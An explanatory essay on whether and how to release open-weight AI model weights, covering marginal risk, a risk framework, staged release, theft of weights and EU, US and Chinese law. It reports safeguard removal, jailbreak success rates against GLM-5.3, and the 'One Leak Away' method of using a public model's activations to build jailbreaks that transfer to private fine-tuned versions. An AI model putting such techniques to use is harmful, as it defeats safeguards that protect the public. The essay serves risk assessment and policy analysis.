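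In a hypothetical example, the strongest available open-weight model scores 70% on a test of dangerous biology. A new model scores 45% with its refusals removed, and intensive training has never added more than 10 points to similar models. The new model would probably reach 55% at most, so the developer can reasonably skip the full test. A model that scored 65% could reach 75%, so it should get the full test.

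Testing effort should depend on a model's capabilities rather than its parameter count. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models could reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

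## Deciding whether and how to release the weights

A company deciding whether to release a model's weights can't rely on its filters, account controls or refusals, so it has to judge the model by what a copy without these safeguards could do. It also has to compare that copy with what attackers can already use. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, as did Thinking Machines before releasing Inkling, and both concluded that their releases would add little or no risk.

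### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents assessing this risk as one way to get the benefits of open models while managing their dangers. The approach is appealing because withholding a model can't prevent harm that people could do just as easily without it. If models that anyone can download already explain how to make a poison at least as well as a new model does, keeping the new model's weights private protects nobody and deprives honest users of a useful tool.

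The answer depends on what the developer compares the model with. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, the Beijing-based safety consultancy Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI recommend comparing a release with both existing tools and proprietary models. But attackers can't strip a hosted model, so it should count only for the help they can get past its safeguards. Marginal risk is then roughly

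M = H(new model, stripped) − H(best existing option, as attackers can use it),

where H is the amount of harmful help an attacker can get. In an invented example, a new model scores 70 once stripped, and the best open-weight rival scores 55. A hosted model would score 85 without its safeguards, but attackers can get only 40 out of it. The release adds 70 − 55 = 15 points. A developer who used the hosted model's 85 as the baseline would wrongly conclude that the release added nothing.

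Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3, which scored about as well as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a broad index of ability, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that the release significantly increased the hacking ability available to criminals. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, so they have a stake in this conclusion, but anyone with the weights can repeat the test.

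A release can also add risk by making an existing ability easier to use. Thinking Machines therefore considered whether Inkling's image and sound processing, or how easily it can be customized, would help attackers even if the model contained no new knowledge.

### Many small increases

Developers that look only at marginal risk can approve every release in a series that becomes dangerous as a whole. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on a test of dangerous ability, and developers agree not to release anything that raises the best score by more than 5 points. Ten releases that each add 4 points would all pass, and the best score would reach 90. The developers would never have to consider whether 90 is acceptable, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

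The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this problem, and Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend that developers periodically check whether the overall trend calls for a different threshold. A fixed limit would be firmer. In the example, a limit of 75 would stop the seventh release, which adds only 4 points but would reach 78.

A fixed limit binds only the developers who accept it. If one company stops at 75 and another releases a model that scores 78, the first company has only delayed the increase. Developers who expect this may decide holding back is pointless, which makes the increase more likely. A limit therefore works best when most leading open-weight developers share it, or when governments enforce it.

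Marginal risk is also hard to measure. Concordia AI and Z.AI acknowledge that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Concordia AI and Z.AI wrote their framework for open-weight models near the frontier, leaving out the many smaller ones that pose little danger. It covers misuse and accidents but not loss of control over AI systems, because they found no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes that risk worse. They recommend judging a release on four dimensions:

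| Dimension | What the developer asks | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where and under what rules will people run the model? | Anyone can run it anywhere, without monitoring |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm? | Every kind of attacker gets the model at once |
| Enabling capability | What harmful tasks could the model make possible? | The developer must count what an attacker could add by fine-tuning |
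| Societal resilience | How well can society withstand and recover from the harm? | Defenders can use the model too |

A release crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three dimensions is more than society's resilience can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release one year and acceptable the next, for instance if software companies have since fixed the flaws it could exploit.

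The framework's second dimension covers four kinds of attacker: ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources like the original developer's. Planning only for ordinary users isn't enough, because they can download a copy whose safeguards a professional team has removed.

Concordia AI and Z.AI conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. A provider's filters and account checks reduce the risk of a hosted model, but nothing replaces them once the weights are released. The conclusion is right, but they don't specify how much lower the threshold should be. They take their limits for weapons and hacking from an earlier framework and leave the adjustment to the developer's overall judgment.

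The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from stripped or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Release the weights, with documentation and later monitoring |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further protection | Release in stages, limit access to vetted users, or host the model while deciding about the weights |
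| Red | The model crosses a limit for a particular kind of harm | Suspend or postpone the release |

Most of the protections available in the yellow zone end when the weights become public. Hosting a model for six months first doesn't make it any less capable once its safeguards are stripped away. A developer should therefore release a yellow model's weights only after the model has become green, either because the developer has reduced its dangerous abilities or because society has become better prepared.

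A developer that discovers a model is dangerous after releasing its weights has few options. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) suggests halting downloads to slow the model's spread and publishing a safer replacement.

### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release lets the developer gather evidence before releasing the weights, which is irreversible. In the stages Thinking Machines describes, defenders get the model first through a monitored interface, so that they can find and fix weaknesses. Vetted groups can then fine-tune it on the company's servers to build defensive tools, and safety researchers can study its activations. Monitored public access shows how people try to misuse the model. At each stage, the company should choose the most open option that the evidence supports, which may mean never releasing the weights.

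Thinking Machines hasn't yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what should stop a release. Without such conditions, a staged release can become a fixed schedule, with the weights released regardless of what happens along the way.

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding software flaws than planned (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). It scored 54.4 on one test of exploiting flaws, up from 24.4 for the previous version. Z.AI first gave access to vetted security partners, then opened it more widely through its interface. The company missed its announced date for the weights and published them on August 28, after what it described as two additional weeks of safety evaluation.

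ChinaTechNews (2026), in an article comparing GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, reports that a researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as the reason for delaying open weights. Concordia AI's framework, which it later wrote with Z.AI, uses GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release.

The delay did little to limit what attackers could do afterward. Z.AI had added request screening, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks, but only the refusal training comes with the weights. Anthropic published its test of those refusals a month after the release, and by October someone was advertising a version with the refusals removed for offensive hacking. In another test, by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open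 model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

GLM-5.3's license also requires a security review, but only for organizations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service. The requirement may improve the behavior of a few large hosting companies, but a criminal with a private copy has no reason to follow the license.

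The delay before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights looked more like scheduling than a precaution. Moonshot AI launched the model in its apps and developer interface on October 23, 2026, and promised that day to release the weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that they were available. Moonshot's main precaution was to reduce the model's hacking ability, which it did before the launch, so it didn't depend on those 12 days. The delay could still have been useful if Moonshot was willing to cancel the release after a bad result, but a public promise makes that harder.

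Two weeks is also short for defenders, who have to gain access, search their software for flaws, write fixes and persuade users to install them. A longer first stage, open to more defenders, would probably do more good than extra days of testing by the developer alone.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A company that withholds its weights delays public access to the model's abilities until another developer releases something comparable. The length of this delay depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

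In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the frontier, depending on the task (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Later estimates are shorter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, put the gap at less than a year on prominent tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a gap of 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

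The institute gave the models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. It was further behind on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The testers hadn't tried to get the best possible performance from the open models, so the true gap may be smaller.

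The open models were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made less progress. An attacker who waits a few months for an open model may therefore get similar ability at a lower price and without the provider's safeguards.

The gap can differ between skills, which a single number doesn't show. GLM-5.3 came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own. Z.AI's figures put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but behind both at exploiting them. The institute's figures cover only hacking, and the gap in biology could be quite different.

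### What withholding achieves

If the gap is 4 to 7 months, the developer of the best closed model can keep its abilities out of public hands for about that long by withholding the weights. Defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of the public, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Finding a flaw helps only if someone fixes it before attackers get a similar model, so a short gap favors organizations that can update their systems quickly.

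Delaying the release of a model's weights by a few months helps less against biological threats than against cyberattacks. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days, but developing a vaccine or getting every DNA supplier to screen its orders takes much longer, so the delay may not give society enough time to prepare for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic. The developer then has more reason to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model, because even a hosted model's weights might be stolen.

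Developers that aren't in the lead gain less by withholding weights. If a company's model is no more dangerous than three models people can already download, keeping its weights private has almost no effect on attackers. If it would be the most dangerous open-weight model by a wide margin, the company can delay attackers' access to its more dangerous abilities until a rival releases weights for a comparable model.

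Every open release gives other developers a stronger model to build on, so a company that releases its weights because it expects rivals to catch up soon may help them catch up sooner. The company should account for this effect when it estimates how long withholding the weights would delay attackers.

### The case for openness

In the joint letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), NVIDIA and 24 other organizations, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, argue for open weights. They say that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. A hospital or bank with an open-weight model can search its own software for flaws without sending confidential code to another company. It can also adapt the model to its systems and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw.

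Vetted access to a hosted model can provide some of these benefits, as Anthropic's work with defenders shows. But the company has to choose whom to admit, and may leave out a small water utility or a security researcher in a poor country. Public weights would reach those defenders, but also every attacker. Attackers can act as soon as they find a flaw, while defenders also have to fix it and distribute the fix. It is therefore usually better to give defenders access first, even if the weights eventually become public.

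The letter also includes the strong argument that outsiders can find problems in an open model that its developer missed. Researchers learned from open weights that a single direction can control refusals, that safety training mostly affects the first few words, and that early claims of tamper resistance were wrong. Most of those experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so releasing the most capable models isn't necessary for much of this research. But results from small models don't always apply to large ones, and researchers who depend on a company for access may find it hard to criticize that company.

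Scrutiny of a released model also has a limit, because people who want to exploit a flaw can keep using the uncorrected version.

A third argument for release is that if only a few companies control the best models, they can set prices, decide what users may do and cut off customers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that keeping some models closed might concentrate a great deal of power. Open weights also let people adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. The largest models still need expensive hardware (Cornelißen puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 GB), so most individuals can't run them at home. But many universities, companies and governments can, so open weights still spread control far beyond a handful of developers.

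Many signers of the letter would profit from openness. NVIDIA sells the processors that run these models, and Meta and Mistral have released models of their own. Companies that sell access to closed models, such as Anthropic, profit from the opposite policy. Both groups' arguments deserve attention on their merits, but neither group is a neutral judge of the risk.

Most of the benefits of releasing weights don't require releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon. These benefits are a good reason to release the great majority of models freely, and to require strong evidence of safety only for the few that would add serious danger if their safeguards were removed.

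### Attacks on private models built from public ones

Releasing a model's weights can put companies that build on it at risk, as well as the public. *One Leak Away* tested whether attackers could use a public model to jailbreak private models fine-tuned from it. The study fine-tuned each of eight public models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, for five tasks, such as programming or mathematics. The attacker had the public model but couldn't send any practice requests to the private version.

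The researchers wrote jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests and counted a success only if the same prompt worked on both the public model and the private one. These are the average success rates for versions of three of the models:

| Method | What the attacker has | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older gradient-guided attack | The public model | 24.4% | 12.4% | 30.0% |
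| Older gradient-guided attack | The private model's weights | 47.4% | 34.8% | 59.0% |
| *One Leak Away*'s attack | The public model | 69.6% | 75.8% | 86.2% |

The new attack uses the public model's activations to find prompts that are likely to still work after fine-tuning. It succeeded 62.6% to 89.0% of the time across all eight public models. Further training on human preferences reduced the success rate only moderately, to between 54% and 76% in a test on one task. Attacks built on an unrelated public model often worked too, though less well, so a company can't fully protect itself by hiding which model it started from.

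An attacker who only wants dangerous information gains little from this, because it would be easier to remove the public model's safeguards and ask it instead. The threat is greater when the private model has something the public one lacks, such as confidential data or permission to act on a company's systems. The private models in the experiment also had no separate filters, which a company could add.

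The result also matters for staged release. Attackers could have used Kimi K3, whose weights were already public, to prepare jailbreaks for K3.1 Pro while Moonshot still hosted it. Nobody has shown that this works on models of that size or after so much further training, but a developer shouldn't assume that a hosted successor to an open model is as hard to attack as an entirely new model.

### Stolen weights

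The joint letter points out that closed models aren't automatically safe, because someone can break into the company that holds them. Withholding a model's weights therefore protects the public only to the extent that the company keeps them secure.

A government or criminal group that steals a model may keep the weights secret to preserve its advantage, whereas a public release makes them available to everyone immediately. But if the thief publishes the weights, the result is the same as an open release, except that nobody has prepared for it.

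The danger is greatest while the model is well ahead of open ones. Suppose a company has a constant 5% chance per year of losing its weights. Over three years, the chance of theft is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

If a comparable open-weight model appears after seven months, a theft after that adds little to the public's risk. The chance of theft within those seven months is about 3%. A company should therefore protect its newest weights most heavily, starting as soon as the model is trained, which may be well before it goes on sale.

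Giving weights to selected outsiders also increases the chance of a leak. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework lists controlled downloads for approved users as one option for models too risky to release openly. If a model would be dangerous in public hands, it is safer to keep the weights on the developer's servers and offer access through an interface.

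### Legal duties in the EU, US and China

The European Union has the most detailed rules of the three. Its AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks, whether or not the weights are public.

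A voluntary Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, helps developers comply with the EU AI Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code emphasizes safeguards before release and clear warnings to the companies that will use the model, because developers can't easily monitor it after releasing its weights. Anyone who modifies a model enough to significantly change its abilities or systemic risk becomes responsible for it as a provider. This rule could cover a company that removes a powerful model's safeguards and sells the result, but it is hard to enforce against an anonymous hobbyist.

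In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable federal rules specifically for open-weight models, only voluntary guidance from NIST. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest frontier developers to publish their safety policies, including how they protect unreleased weights. NIST also tests some models after release. It published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability in September 2026, almost three weeks after the weights became public.

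China's 2023 rules for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. They mainly cover content, intellectual property and users' rights, with less on testing for dangerous abilities. TC260, a national standards committee, also recommends in its safety framework that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, list prohibited uses and warn users about the risks of models they download. Z.AI and Moonshot appear to have decided largely on their own what to remove or delay.

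Neither laws nor licenses settle who is responsible when someone modifies a released model and uses it to cause harm. Licenses can prohibit such uses, but developers struggle to enforce them. Meta's license banned military use, yet its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes. A strict law in one country can't keep its residents from downloading a model published in another. Countries that disagree about openness therefore still share an interest in how developers test the most dangerous models before release.
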